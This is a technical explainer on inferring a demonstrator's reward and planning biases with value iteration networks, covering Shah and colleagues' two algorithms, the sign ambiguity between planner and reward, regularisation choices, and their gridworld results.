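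Stopping early therefore produces the myopia described earlier. Suppose we add a reward of 0.1 on the first square and the person starts on the second. After three updates, the Q-value is 0.171 for stepping left and zero for stepping right, so the person goes left. Yet staying on the first square forever would earn a discounted total of only 1, while walking to the large reward from the second square is worth 7.29.

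The researcher fixes the number of updates, K, before training, so the network cannot learn it. A network with ten updates can still approximate someone who plans three steps ahead, because smaller transition weights act like a lower discount factor. Distant rewards then fade gradually instead of vanishing at a sharp limit. Too few updates are harder to make up for. Lee and colleagues calculate that K updates with a three-by-three window draw on an area 3 + 2K squares wide. When K is 10, that is 23 squares, or 11 in each direction from the center, so no choice of weights can carry value from a reward twenty squares away along a row.

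### Which biases fit

Overconfidence and underconfidence fit the network best because they are changes to the transition weights. The table gives the weights for the earlier example, where the discount factor is 0.9 and a step succeeds with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. The two biased planners distort the probabilities with the power n, as before.

| Planner | Weight on the intended square | Weight on each side |
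|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| Overconfident (n = 2) | 0.87 | 0.014 |
| Underconfident (n = 0.5) | 0.53 | 0.19 |

These weights store the person's distorted probabilities, but not the rule that distorts them. Shah explained to Filan that the true transition probabilities were the same in all the gridworlds, so the network could learn a single distorted set. If the same person moved to an icy grid where steps succeed only 60 per cent of the time, the network would still use the old weights. A model that had learned the power n could calculate the new distorted probabilities.

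The network models hyperbolic discounting less well because all K updates share the same weights, so each extra step of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor. With k = 1, a hyperbolic discounter multiplies rewards by 0.50, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.20 at delays of one to four steps. A constant factor of 0.6 gives 0.60, 0.36, 0.22 and 0.13, which is too high for the first two steps and too low for the next two.

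A VIN could represent the naive hyperbolic discounter exactly if each update had its own reward weight, equal to the hyperbolic discount at that delay. But separate weights make the network harder to train. When Tamar and colleagues gave every update its own weights on 16×16 grids, the share of successful routes fell from 99.3 to 95.6 per cent, and from 98.2 to 91.9 per cent with a fifth of the training data.

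Even separate weights would not be enough to model the sophisticated discounter. The network would need to choose an action using the future self's values and then pass on the value the present self assigns to that action, but a VIN's maximum step uses the same numbers for both.

Errors tied to particular places or objects are also hard for a VIN to represent. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models drivers who pay too little attention to some objects, such as someone from southern California who plans as if ice on the road were not there. A VIN cannot use one set of probabilities on ice and another on dry road, so it would have to imitate this driver by adjusting the proxy reward around the ice. It also has no memory of earlier moves, so the design does not suit someone who gives up after two failed attempts or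 learns the layout along the way.

When Filan asked which of the simulated biases the network could express, Shah said it probably could not compute them exactly but could come very close. He was unsure whether it had enough layers even for overconfidence and underconfidence.

### A built-in preference for planning

An inductive bias is a learning system's tendency to favour some explanations over others before it has any data. A VIN favours explanations in which behaviour comes from spreading values across a map and moving towards the highest ones. With five actions and a single reward map, the planning loop has only 90 weights, whatever the size of the grid, so it has little capacity to memorise what to do on particular maps.

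Tamar and colleagues tested the VIN on 28×28 grids with unfamiliar obstacles. It reached the goal 97 per cent of the time, compared with 74 and 77 per cent for two conventional convolutional networks. Yet the three networks predicted single moves about equally well, with error rates of 11 per cent for the VIN and 13 and 9 per cent for the other two. The VIN's errors tended to fall on less important parts of the route. Accuracy on single moves is therefore a poor guide to whether a network has learned to plan.

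Lee and colleagues doubted that the value-iteration structure was responsible. They replaced the maximum step with a long short-term memory unit, a standard component with adjustable gates that control what it keeps from one update to the next. Their gated path planning network kept the sliding windows but no longer had to resemble value iteration. If the VIN's structure aided learning, its advantage should have been greatest when data was scarce. But with 10,000 training mazes of 15×15 squares, the gated network found shortest paths from 97.8 per cent of positions and the VIN from 90.3 per cent, a wider gap than with 25,000 mazes. They suggest that the structure may not help, or that VINs are so hard to train that any benefit is lost.

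Planning can also develop in networks without this structure. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a planning circuit inside a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. So the case for using a VIN to model a person is that its weights can naturally be read as beliefs about where each step leads, not that it is the best learner. However, training may not produce weights that anyone can read that way. Lee and colleagues inspected a trained VIN to find out why it did so well with one type of movement, and they found no explanation in the weights.

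The structure also does not determine the sign of the reward. Negating the weights applied to the reward function in a VIN's first layer gives a second network that fits the demonstrator equally well when paired with the negated reward. Shah and colleagues regularise the network by penalising the sum of its squared weights, which is the same for both networks because squaring removes the sign. This confirms Shah's earlier suspicion about regularisation for this architecture and penalty.

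### Ten updates and an extra layer

Shah and colleagues used ten updates on 14×14 grids. Tamar and colleagues had used ten for 8×8 maps and twenty for 16×16 maps in some of their experiments. The same ratio of updates to grid width would give 17 or 18 updates for a 14×14 grid. Walking between opposite corners of a grid that size takes 26 steps even without walls. Shah told Filan that a VIN can reproduce value iteration exactly if its horizon is long enough, but that the horizon of his VIN was probably too short.

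Lee and colleagues' results give some idea of the loss in accuracy. On 15×15 mazes, a VIN with a three-by-three window found shortest paths from 79.0 per cent of positions with ten updates and 93.4 per cent with twenty. The mazes probably had more winding routes than Shah and colleagues' gridworlds, where the loss may therefore have been smaller.

A short horizon can also distort the inferred reward. If a demonstrator sets off along a corridor for a reward fifteen steps away, a network with ten updates cannot connect the first few steps to that reward. Only a closer reward would explain those steps in the model, so reward inference may add one that the demonstrator never cared about.

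The other change to the original design was an extra convolutional layer in the part of the network that computes the proxy reward. Shah added it after his network kept learning poorly. He tried to work out by hand which weights would make it plan optimally, and found that none would. With the extra layer, such weights existed, and the trained network also did much better. He thought that several layers might be necessary to represent the rewards and transitions together, but was not sure. That would make sense, since information about walls has to pass through the proxy reward.

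Filan asked why Shah had not kept the weights he worked out by hand. Shah recalled that they gave the right policy but unreliable Q-values. For example, the best action might score 3.3 and the next best 3.25. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action would still behave correctly, but the Boltzmann rule gives the better of the two only a 51 per cent chance. The network would therefore be a poor fit for a demonstrator who consistently chooses the best action.

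### From behaviour back to the reward

Once the network has learned how the demonstrator plans, Shah and colleagues freeze its weights and search for the reward function that best explains the behaviour. They start with a guess, let the network compute a policy from it, and measure the mismatch with the demonstrator's policy π:

L = −Σ π(a|x) · log P(a|x)

The cross-entropy loss is large when the network gives low probability to actions that the demonstrator takes. Backpropagation works back through the layers to calculate how a small increase in each square's reward would change the loss. Gradient descent then moves each reward a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats. Ordinary network training works the same way, except that the weights change and the input stays fixed.

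In the earlier strip example with two updates, the observer initially guesses zero reward everywhere, then watches the person step right from square 4. The network initially gives each of the three actions a probability of one third. If the reward function serves directly as the reward map, the slope of the loss is −0.6 for square 5, +0.3 for squares 3 and 4, and zero for squares 1 and 2. A full step against these slopes changes the rewards to 0.6 on square 5 and −0.3 on squares 3 and 4, which raises the probability of stepping right from 33 to 53 per cent. Squares 1 and 2 stay at zero because they are too far away to affect the prediction.

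The frozen weights determine what the observer concludes about the reward. For example, the overconfident demonstrator walks past a square with a reward of −10, although a detour would have reduced the total reward by only 0.5. With accurate weights, the network predicts a 10 per cent chance of slipping onto that square, so the choice is consistent only with a penalty below 5. With the learned overconfident weights, the predicted chance is about 1.5 per cent, so the choice is consistent with any penalty up to 33, including the true penalty of 10.

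During backpropagation, the maximum step passes the gradient back only through the winning action, so a reward on a route that currently looks second best may not be adjusted, even if it is the one the person wants. Replacing the maximum with log-sum-exp, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials, can fix this because it is close to the maximum but responds to every action. Shah and colleagues tested an exact planner built this way on optimal demonstrators and recovered nearly all of the attainable reward, considerably more than with the VIN. This suggests that in these small grids backpropagation could find good rewards when the planner was exact, and that most of the shortfall came from the learned network.

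Inversion may be harder in other settings. In *Contrastive Diffusion Guidance for Spatial Inverse Problems*, Basu, Amballa and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct a home's floor plan from the paths someone walked in it. They sent gradients through three differentiable planners and found the search unstable. Most points on a floor plan have no effect on the best path, but opening one small door can redirect all of it. They stopped differentiating through a planner and trained a separate network to judge whether a path and a floor plan match.

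Rewards can behave in the same way, since a small change may switch the best route from one goal to another. But Shah and colleagues had a much easier problem, because they knew where the walls were and observed the demonstrator's policy in every square rather than just a few walks.

### Better planners since

Shah and colleagues expected their method to improve as differentiable planners did, and these have since improved a great deal. Much of the work has gone into planning further ahead. This takes more updates, each of which adds a layer, and in a very deep network the gradients tend to shrink to nothing or grow without limit.

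*Highway Value Iteration Networks* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) added gates and shortcuts between layers, which made it possible to train VINs with hundreds of layers. The same group's 5,000-layer network, DT-VIN, connects many intermediate layers directly to the training loss. It also uses the nearby part of the map to compute a separate set of transition weights for each square, and forces each set to behave like probabilities. The group measured how often four designs reached the goal in mazes. The columns give the length of the shortest path in steps.

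| Network | 35×35 maze, 1–100 | 35×35 maze, 200–300 | 100×100 maze, 1–600 | 100×100 maze, 1,200–1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIN | 68.4% | 0% | 45.1% | 0% |
| Gated network | 95.7% | 0% | 75.7% | 0% |
| Highway VIN | 90.7% | 54.4% | 69.1% | 0% |
| DT-VIN | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 88.7% |

DT-VIN would remove two of the obstacles to modelling a person on a small grid. Its horizon is far longer than such a grid requires, and its transition weights can differ between a wall and an open square, or between ice and dry road. But this also lets the planner's errors differ by type of place, so there are more ways to explain a detour without changing the reward. The training method also uses the length of the shortest path in each task. This suits a network learning to plan optimally, but a biased demonstrator may take a different route.

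Implicit differentiation avoids working back through every layer. With enough updates, value iteration settles on values v that another update would leave unchanged, so that v = f(v, r), where f is one update. Zhao, Xu and Wong (2022), in *Scaling up and Stabilizing Differentiable Planning with Implicit Differentiation*, calculate the slope from this equation alone:

∂v/∂r = (I − ∂f/∂v)⁻¹ · ∂f/∂r

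Here I is the identity matrix. On the last square of the strip, the equation is v = r + 0.9v, so v = 10r and the slope is 10. The amount of computation this takes does not grow with the number of updates. In a test of navigation from images, averaged over several settings, the method raised the success rate of a gated network from 82 to 99 per cent. It did not help the plain VIN, which scored 66 per cent without it and 63 per cent with it.

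Implicit differentiation is a poor match for myopia because it assumes that the values have settled, while a myopic person acts on values that are still changing. After only ten updates, the slope on the last square is 6.5 because the values have not yet settled. Zhao and colleagues saw performance drop with about ten updates, and recommend ordinary backpropagation in that case.

Other designs handle missing information. In *Information-Based Value Iteration Networks for Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2026) built a planner for places that are hard to tell apart, which deliberately overemphasises reducing uncertainty before pursuing rewards. That may be useful for a robot, but using it to model a person would mean assuming a particular bias in advance.

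The 2019 experiments appear to be the only published attempts to learn a demonstrator's biases with a VIN or one of its successors. Some other work comes close. *Capability Iteration Network for Robot Path Planning* (2021) mentions a system for planetary rovers that combined a VIN with inverse reinforcement learning, but its purpose was to find good paths. *Trailblazer* (2025) learns traversal costs for different kinds of off-road terrain by comparing a differentiable planner's paths with known good ones. *DAA* (2025) also learns how smooth the demonstrated paths are, which is at least a feature of how the demonstrator plans.

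Banerjee and colleagues estimate biases, but they take the reward function as given and describe the driver's attention with a few parameters. They use exact planning in a small gridworld and a pretrained driving network for realistic traffic.

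## Training the planner and the reward from a near-optimal start

To infer rewards with a value iteration network, Shah and colleagues need network weights that match how the demonstrator plans and rewards that match what the demonstrator wants. They know neither at the start, and they propose two algorithms. Algorithm 1 learns the planner from tasks for which researchers have both the demonstrator's behaviour and the true reward. Algorithm 2 has no such tasks, so it assumes the demonstrator is near-optimal. It first trains the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusts the planner and the rewards to fit the demonstrator's behaviour.

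### Three kinds of training

Both algorithms work on a list of tasks at once. Task i has a world model wᵢ, a reward function rᵢ and the policy πᵢ that the demonstrator follows in it. The network f, with weights θ, turns a world model and a reward function into a predicted policy. The total loss adds up the mismatches between the predicted and actual policies:

L(θ, R) = Σ ℓ(f(wᵢ, rᵢ; θ), πᵢ)

Here R is the list of reward functions and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss for a single task. Gradient descent can lower the total by changing the weights, the rewards or both, which gives three operations:

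| Operation | Held fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Train the planner | Rewards R | The weights θ with the lowest L(θ, R) |
| Train the reward | Weights θ | The rewards R with the lowest L(θ, R) |
| Train both | Neither | The pair (θ, R) with the lowest L(θ, R) |

Gradient descent may stop at a planner and reward that are only locally optimal, so the result can depend on where the search begins.

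The loss depends only on predicted actions, so it is the same for the true planner and reward as for the inverted-reward solution. When the researcher trains the planner and reward together, something other than the loss must determine which solution training produces.

The two unknowns also differ greatly in size. Each 14×14 grid has 196 squares, each with an unknown reward. Shah and colleagues gave Algorithm 2 the demonstrator's policies on 8,000 grids, so it had to infer about 1.6 million rewards but only one set of network weights for the planner. They attach rewards to squares, not actions, which rules out the reward function that gives the demonstrator a reward for each action they already take. They also assume the observer sees complete policies, though they say it is easy to adapt the algorithms to recorded walks.

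### One planner for many tasks

Both algorithms need the demonstrator to plan in the same way in sufficiently similar environments. When Filan asked exactly what this meant, Shah replied that he couldn't write down a formal definition. A planner could use one rule in the environment where a ball sits on top of a vase and an unrelated rule everywhere else, and it would still technically be a single planner. Shah meant a reasonable or simple planner that works across all the tasks. He thought some appeal to simplicity was unavoidable, since even predicting that the sun will shine tomorrow means dismissing the hypothesis that a hidden god is about to turn it off.

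In the code, the assumption amounts to using one neural network for every grid. Shah told Filan that neural networks tend towards simplicity, so the shared network acts roughly like a preference for simple planners. Shah and colleagues strengthen this preference with a penalty of 0.0001 on the network's squared weights, but put no penalty on the rewards.

Some theory supports treating small weights as a sign of simplicity. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that minimising the size of a network's weights already gives a very strong preference for functions that short programs can compute. But a preference for simple functions need not lead to correct ones. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) surveys explanations of why large networks perform well on new data, and concludes that the recent ones lack a proof connecting an individual network's simplicity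 to its success.

The more convincing argument is that a value iteration network's planning loop is too small to memorise a separate policy for each of thousands of grids. This counts against the rulebook planner, but not against a planner that minimises reward.

The assumption could also fail for real people in a less contrived way. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) considers people whose planning depth changes with the situation. A chess player may look one move ahead in a quiet position and six in a sharp one. A single rule may still determine both depths, but a network with a fixed number of updates would have to approximate it, and could wrongly model shallow planning as indifference to distant rewards. The paper describes inferring rewards and changing planning depth together as underexplored.

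### Algorithm 1: learn the planner first

Algorithm 1 first trains the planner on tasks where it has the world models, the true rewards and the demonstrator's policies, so the planner's weights are the only unknown. It then freezes those weights and trains the rewards on the remaining tasks. Shah and colleagues used 7,000 policies with known rewards for the first step and inferred the rewards behind another 1,000 in the second. The algorithm doesn't need to assume that the demonstrator is near-optimal, because the known rewards show whether the person pursues or avoids what they want. It still needs the shared-planner assumption, because it applies biases learned on one set of grids to another.

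### Algorithm 2: start from an optimal planner

Algorithm 2 replaces the known-reward tasks with simulated ones. Its six lines are:

1. Generate random world models and reward functions.
2. Compute an optimal policy for each with value iteration.
3. Train the planner on these simulated tasks. This produces the initial weights, θ_init.
4. Freeze those weights and train the rewards on the demonstrator's policies. This produces the initial rewards, R_init.
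5. Train both the planner and the rewards on the demonstrator's policies, starting from θ_init and R_init.
6. Return the rewards.

Shah and colleagues simulated 7,000 optimal policies for the first three lines. These lines require no human data, because a computer can generate as many optimal policies for small grids as needed. The resulting planner is only approximately optimal because the network has to learn value iteration from examples.

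Through line 4, the algorithm performs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning under the assumption of optimality, except that a network replaces the exact planner. If it stopped there, it would attribute all of the demonstrator's systematic mistakes to the reward function. From line 5 on, it can attribute some of them to the planner.

The earlier example of an overconfident demonstrator shows how this might happen. If the person plans accurately, walking past the square with a reward of −10 implies a penalty below 5. Suppose the person also declines a shortcut straight through the square that would have saved 8. An accurate planner expects to land on the square with probability 0.8, so declining implies a penalty above 10, and no penalty fits both choices.

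An overconfident planner can fit both choices. The first choice then allows any penalty up to 33, and the second requires one above about 8, because the planner puts the chance of landing on the square at about 97 per cent. The true penalty of 10 satisfies both. Line 4 leaves a mismatch that no change to the rewards can remove, but line 5 can reduce it by moving the transition weights towards overconfidence. All the grids share these weights, so similar mismatches on other grids push the weights in the same direction.

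Without the declined shortcut, line 4 would set a penalty below 5 and the network would predict the person's behaviour well, leaving no mismatch for line 5 to correct by revising the penalty or the planner. This is a weakness of training the rewards first, because they are fitted to explain as much of the bias as they can before the planner is free to change. The loss does not penalise the rewards, so nothing in it favours attributing that bias to the planner afterwards.

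The algorithm returns the rewards and discards the planner. As Shah explained to Filan, the researchers then run an exact planner on the inferred rewards, so that the machine pursues the person's goals without repeating their biases.

### Why the start determines the sign

The following toy model is an illustration and does not come from Shah and colleagues. A person repeatedly chooses between two doors. The number r is how much more they want what is behind the left door than what is behind the right one, and a single number θ describes their planner. They choose the left door with probability

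σ(θr) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θr))

The person tends to choose the door they want if θ is positive and the other door if θ is negative. They prefer the left door, so the true r is positive.

An observer sees the person choose the left door 88 per cent of the time, which requires θr = 2. The pair θ = 1 and r = 2 fits perfectly and describes someone who wants the left door and usually chooses it. But the pair θ = −1 and r = −2 fits equally well and describes someone who wants the right door and usually fails to choose it.

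A second pair of doors would not settle the matter, because reversing θ and both rewards would still leave every prediction unchanged.

Now suppose the observer trains θ and r together by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The two numbers change at the rates

dθ/dt = (0.88 − σ(θr)) · r

dr/dt = (0.88 − σ(θr)) · θ

Multiplying the first equation by θ and the second by r gives the same right-hand side, so θ² and r² change at the same rate and θ² − r² stays constant. If training starts at θ = 1 and r = 0, that constant is 1. Then θ² = 1 + r², so θ can never reach zero and stays positive. Training ends where θr = 2, near θ = 1.60 and r = 1.25, and the observer correctly infers that the person wants the left door.

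Other starting points lead elsewhere:

| Start (θ, r) | What changes | End (θ, r) | Inferred preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Both | (1.60, 1.25) | Left (correct) |
| (−0.1, 0) | Both | (−1.42, −1.41) | Right |
| (1, −2) | Both | (−1, −2) | Right |
| (1, −2) | Reward only | (1, 2) | Left (correct) |

The planner in the second row begins with only a slight tendency to choose the unwanted door. The first change to r is negative because θ is negative, and that change makes θ more negative. A planner that starts at −0.1 therefore becomes a strong minimiser, whereas one that starts at +0.1 ends near (1.42, 1.41).

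The initial reward matters as well as the initial planner. In the third row, the planner starts out right but the reward starts out badly wrong. θ² − r² is −3, so r can't cross zero but θ can. Training leaves the reward wrong and fits the behaviour by turning the planner into a minimiser. Line 4 of Algorithm 2 avoids this by freezing the planner at θ = 1, as the last row shows. The only way to fit the behaviour is then to move r from −2 to 2.

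The scale remains unresolved. The pairs (1, 2), (1.60, 1.25) and (2, 1) all predict 88 per cent, so the observer cannot tell a strong preference pursued carelessly from a weak one pursued carefully. This does not matter if the machine only has to choose a door, because positive rescaling does not change which door is best, but it would matter if the machine had to weigh the person's preference against someone else's.

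Larger networks have a similar conserved quantity. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, studied networks whose output stays the same when one layer is multiplied by a positive number and another is divided by the same number. They proved that gradient flow keeps the difference between the layers' sums of squared weights constant, including in convolutional networks.

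When the algorithm trains the rewards alongside a value iteration network, they behave like an extra layer. Doubling the weights that the network applies to the rewards and halving every reward leaves its predictions unchanged. Without a penalty on the weights, gradient flow would therefore conserve the sum of those squared weights minus the sum of the squared rewards. The second sum covers rewards for 8,000 grids, so the difference is probably negative, as it was for the start at (1, −2). If it is, conservation alone would not stop the planner from changing sign. Algorithm 2 more likely avoids this because line 4 has already found rewards that fit the behaviour under optimal planning, so only small errors remain to change the planner.

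### How near is near?

Starting from an optimal planner was essential in the gridworld experiments, where joint training from an arbitrary start recovered almost none of the available reward. But it is an indirect way to assume that the demonstrator is near-optimal, because Shah and colleagues want the planner's decisions to be nearly optimal, whereas the initialization sets the weights from which gradient descent moves away in small steps.

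Nearby weights need not produce similar decisions. In the toy model, θ = 3 and θ = −1 are equally far from the optimal start at θ = 1. If r is 2, the planner with θ = 3 chooses the better door 99.8 per cent of the time, while the planner with θ = −1 chooses it 12 per cent of the time. Similarly, the sign change that turns a value iteration network into a minimiser leaves most of its weights unchanged.

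Similar decisions can also come from very different weights. *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (2018) tracked an image classifier trained from three random starting points. The weights started far apart and moved further apart during training, but the three networks computed nearly the same function at first and improved along similar paths, with their functions diverging only late in training. Distance between weights is therefore a poor measure of how much two planners differ.

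Planners that agree on most decisions can still differ greatly in how much reward they collect. In the earlier strip of five squares, each step spent on the last square earns a reward of 1. Suppose someone steps right from squares 1, 2 and 4 and stays on square 5, but steps left from square 3. They match the optimal policy on four of the five squares. But if they start from square 1, they move back and forth between squares 2 and 3 forever and collect nothing, while the best achievable return is 6.56. A numerical limit on the suboptimality gap would rule this person out, but only requiring their policy to resemble the optimal one might not.

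How much the starting point affects the result also depends on the step size. In the toy model, gradient flow conserves θ² − r², but a gradient step of size a multiplies it by 1 − a²g², which shrinks it. Here g is the gap between the predicted and observed probabilities. With a step size of 1, a start at (1, 0) ends near (1.55, 1.29), rather than near (1.60, 1.25) as under gradient flow. *The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) derives the same rule for two numbers trained to multiply to 1 under a squared-error loss.

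Moderate steps like these change only the scale, but larger ones can change the sign. In Hofmann's model, suppose both numbers start at 2. Their product is 4, which is too large by 3, so the slope for each number is 3 × 2 = 6. With a step size of 0.1, both numbers move to 1.4 and then settle at 1. With a step size of 0.5, both jump past zero to the inverted solution at −1, where training stops because the product is also 1.

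Training time matters too. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, examined a known result about stopping gradient descent early when fitting a straight-line model by least squares. Stopping after t steps gives exactly the same weights as training to the end with a quadratic penalty on the distance from the start. For a single weight, the strength of the penalty is

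λ = s / ((1 − ηs)⁻ᵗ − 1)

where η is the step size and s measures how sharply the loss curves. If s is 1 and η is 0.1, each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance to the best fit. After 10 steps the weight has covered 65 per cent of the distance, which corresponds to a penalty of 0.54. After 100 steps the penalty is below 0.00003, and the starting point has almost no influence.

The starting point has a more lasting effect where the data barely constrain the weights. If s is 0.01, a weight covers only about 10 per cent of the distance in 100 steps. If the loss is flat in some direction, the weight never moves in that direction. This helps Algorithm 2, because the ambiguity between planner and reward arises when different pairs predict the same behaviour. Long training can correct the planner where its predictions don't match the behaviour, while largely keeping the initial choice among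 pairs that fit equally well.

That is only a rough guide to what happens in a value iteration network, whose loss is not quadratic. Rudoler and colleagues also tried to describe dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, as a single quadratic penalty, but in deep networks the penalty explained only a small part of dropout's effect.

Shah had no compelling explanation for why a reward minimiser was not, in practice, near a reward maximiser, but the toy model suggests a partial one. Moving θ gradually from positive to negative means passing through zero, where the planner predicts 50 per cent whatever r is. The cross-entropy loss there is 0.69, compared with 0.37 at the best fit, and gradient descent with small steps does not climb from a low loss to a higher one. In a network with many weights, gradient descent might still avoid this barrier by changing some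 weights while others keep the predictions dependent on the reward. Nobody has shown that the barrier is as hard to avoid in a value iteration network as it is with the single parameter θ.

### A penalty in place of a starting point

Filan thought initialisation was a strange way to express the near-optimality assumption, precisely because its strength depends on the step size and the length of training. He suggested keeping the weights of an optimal planner as a reference and penalising the squared distance from them throughout training. Line 5 would then minimise

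L(θ, R) + (α/2) · ‖θ − θ_init‖²

The coefficient α sets the strength of the assumption. A very large α keeps the planner at θ_init, so the method reduces to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with an assumed optimal planner. At α = 0, only the planner's starting point favours optimality.

Shah replied that he had used initialisation because it was the first approach he thought of and it seemed to work reasonably well. He didn't think he had considered a penalty, but agreed that it would be easier to control and seemed better. He was less keen on Filan's other suggestion, a fully Bayesian treatment, because someone would have to design the space of possible planners. Filan remarked that a penalty is already implicitly Bayesian. Shah agreed, and suspected that the same was true of initialisation once the training settings were fixed. For least squares, the early-stopping result supports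 this, since a quadratic penalty is equivalent to a Gaussian prior centred on the starting weights.

The penalty that Shah and colleagues did use pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards the optimal planner, which makes the scale problem worse in the toy model. Any positive θ fits the behaviour if r = 2/θ, and r is not penalised, so the penalty keeps falling as θ approaches zero and r grows. Filan's penalty, with θ_init = 1, is zero at (1, 2) and 2α at the inverted solution (−1, −2), so it selects the correct sign and fixes the scale. That scale is only a convention, though, since the observed choices fit (2, 1) just as well.

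Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018) had already tested this kind of penalty in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, where they adapted image classifiers trained on large databases to smaller tasks, such as telling 120 breeds of dog apart. They found that some weights moved far from their initial values during the second round of training, which lost knowledge that could have helped with the new task. An ordinary penalty encourages this by pulling every weight towards zero. Penalising the distance from the initial weights instead gave better accuracy, and they recommended it as the standard method.

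Later results suggest that the benefit depends on how similar the old and new tasks are. *Rethinking the Hyperparameters for Fine-tuning* (2020) reports that the ordinary penalty was very competitive on datasets of birds, cars, aircraft and flowers, which differed more from the original training data. Reward inference could have a similar problem if the demonstrator plans very differently from an optimal agent. A strong penalty would then hold the planner near the wrong reference, and the rewards would have to account for the difference.

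A penalty on weights also has the problem that the distance between two planners' weights is a poor guide to how differently they behave. Li and colleagues tested a version that multiplies each weight's squared change by an estimate of how strongly the network's predictions respond to that weight. This would allow large changes that hardly affect the planner's decisions and discourage small ones that affect them a lot. A more direct option would be to keep the simulated tasks from lines 1 and 2 in the training data during line 5, and penalise the planner whenever its decisions on them differ from the optimal ones. Because those tasks have known rewards, a planner that minimised reward would get nearly every decision wrong and receive a large penalty, however close its weights were to those of an optimal planner.

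Researchers still have to choose α for any of these penalties. Li and colleagues chose it by cross-validation, testing several values on labelled images held back from training. Testing values of α on held-back demonstrator behaviour would not distinguish the true explanation from the inverted one, because both predict that behaviour equally well. To choose α by how well it recovers the reward, researchers need simulated demonstrators whose biases resemble those of real people, or some tasks where they already know what the person wants.

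## What the gridworld experiments found

Shah and colleagues tested both algorithms on simulated demonstrators. They hypothesized that learning an unknown bias leads to better inferred rewards than assuming the wrong planner. The average scores support this, but most of the improvement came from learning how random the demonstrator's choices were, and much less from learning systematic biases.

### Twelve demonstrators

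Each run used randomly generated 14×14 grids. Each grid had seven squares with a positive or negative reward, all reachable from the starting square, and walls took up at most half of the grid. The twelve demonstrators were an optimal planner and the five biased planners described earlier, each in a noise-free version and a noisy version that followed the Boltzmann rule. Each algorithm received 8,000 policies from a given demonstrator, and Shah and colleagues averaged the results over ten runs with different random seeds.

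Each method's score, called percent reward, was the true reward an exact planner collected by maximising the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum available. A score of 100 means the planner did as well as if it had known the true reward function. Shah told Filan that the positive and negative rewards in these grids were fairly symmetric, so maximising a random reward function would score about zero on average. Scores can fall below zero if the inferred reward function leads the planner to squares it should avoid.

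The comparison methods assumed that the demonstrator was either optimal or Boltzmann-rational. For each assumption, Shah and colleagues trained a VIN on policies from a simulated demonstrator of that kind, froze its weights and used it to infer rewards. This gave all the methods the same imperfect type of planner, so differences between their scores came from what the network had learned about the demonstrator. In practice, a researcher who made either assumption would use an exact planner, and Shah acknowledged to Filan that anyone willing to assume Boltzmann rationality would get better results without the network.

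### Scores with and without noise

The table gives the percent reward for each demonstrator. The last column gives the results when an exact planner that assumes optimality replaces the VIN. The paper's margins of error are mostly between 1 and 3 points.

| Demonstrator | VIN, assumes optimal | VIN, assumes Boltzmann | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 | Exact, assumes optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
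| **Noise-free** | | | | | |
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Sophisticated | 87.5 | 77.1 | 91.8 | 87.9 | 96.7 |
| Myopic | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Underconfident | 88.0 | 74.7 | 86.7 | 88.5 | 98.9 |
| *Average* | 86.6 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 87.0 | 95.8 |
| **Noisy** | | | | | |
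| Unbiased | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Naive | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Sophisticated | 51.5 | 74.5 | 98.8 | 77.0 | 48.0 |
| Myopic | 77.7 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 83.4 |
| Overconfident | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
| Underconfident | 86.7 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| *Average* | 47.4 | 84.8 | 92.5 | 85.8 | 48.1 |
| **All twelve** | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

Over all twelve demonstrators, both learning algorithms beat both fixed assumptions. Algorithm 2 scored 86.4, compared with 79.7 for assuming Boltzmann rationality and 67.0 for assuming optimality.

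Algorithm 2's advantage looks smaller when the demonstrators are split by noise. On the noise-free ones it scored 87.0, compared with 86.6 for assuming optimality. On the noisy ones it scored 85.8, compared with 84.8 for assuming Boltzmann rationality. The fixed assumptions fell well behind only when they were wrong about the noise. A researcher who knew whether the demonstrator was noisy, but nothing about any bias, could pick the matching assumption each time and average 85.7, less than a point below Algorithm 2.

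Algorithm 2 is therefore useful mainly to someone who doesn't know which assumption holds. A wrong guess loses 12 points on the noise-free demonstrators and 37 on the noisy ones. But real people are always somewhat inconsistent, so the noisy results better indicate how the method might do with them. On the noisy demonstrators overall, the algorithm was only one point better than the standard Boltzmann assumption, and on the noisy naive demonstrator it was slightly worse.

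Up to line 4, before joint training, Algorithm 2 is the same as the VIN that assumes optimality, so the difference between their scores in the table shows what Algorithm 2 gains by adjusting the planner. Joint training raised the score by 83 points for the noisy unbiased demonstrator and by 79 for the noisy overconfident one. For the five biased demonstrators without noise, the change ranged from a loss of 0.8 to a gain of 1.1. Joint training therefore did little to correct for systematic mistakes, and mostly adapted a network trained to plan optimally to account for random choices.

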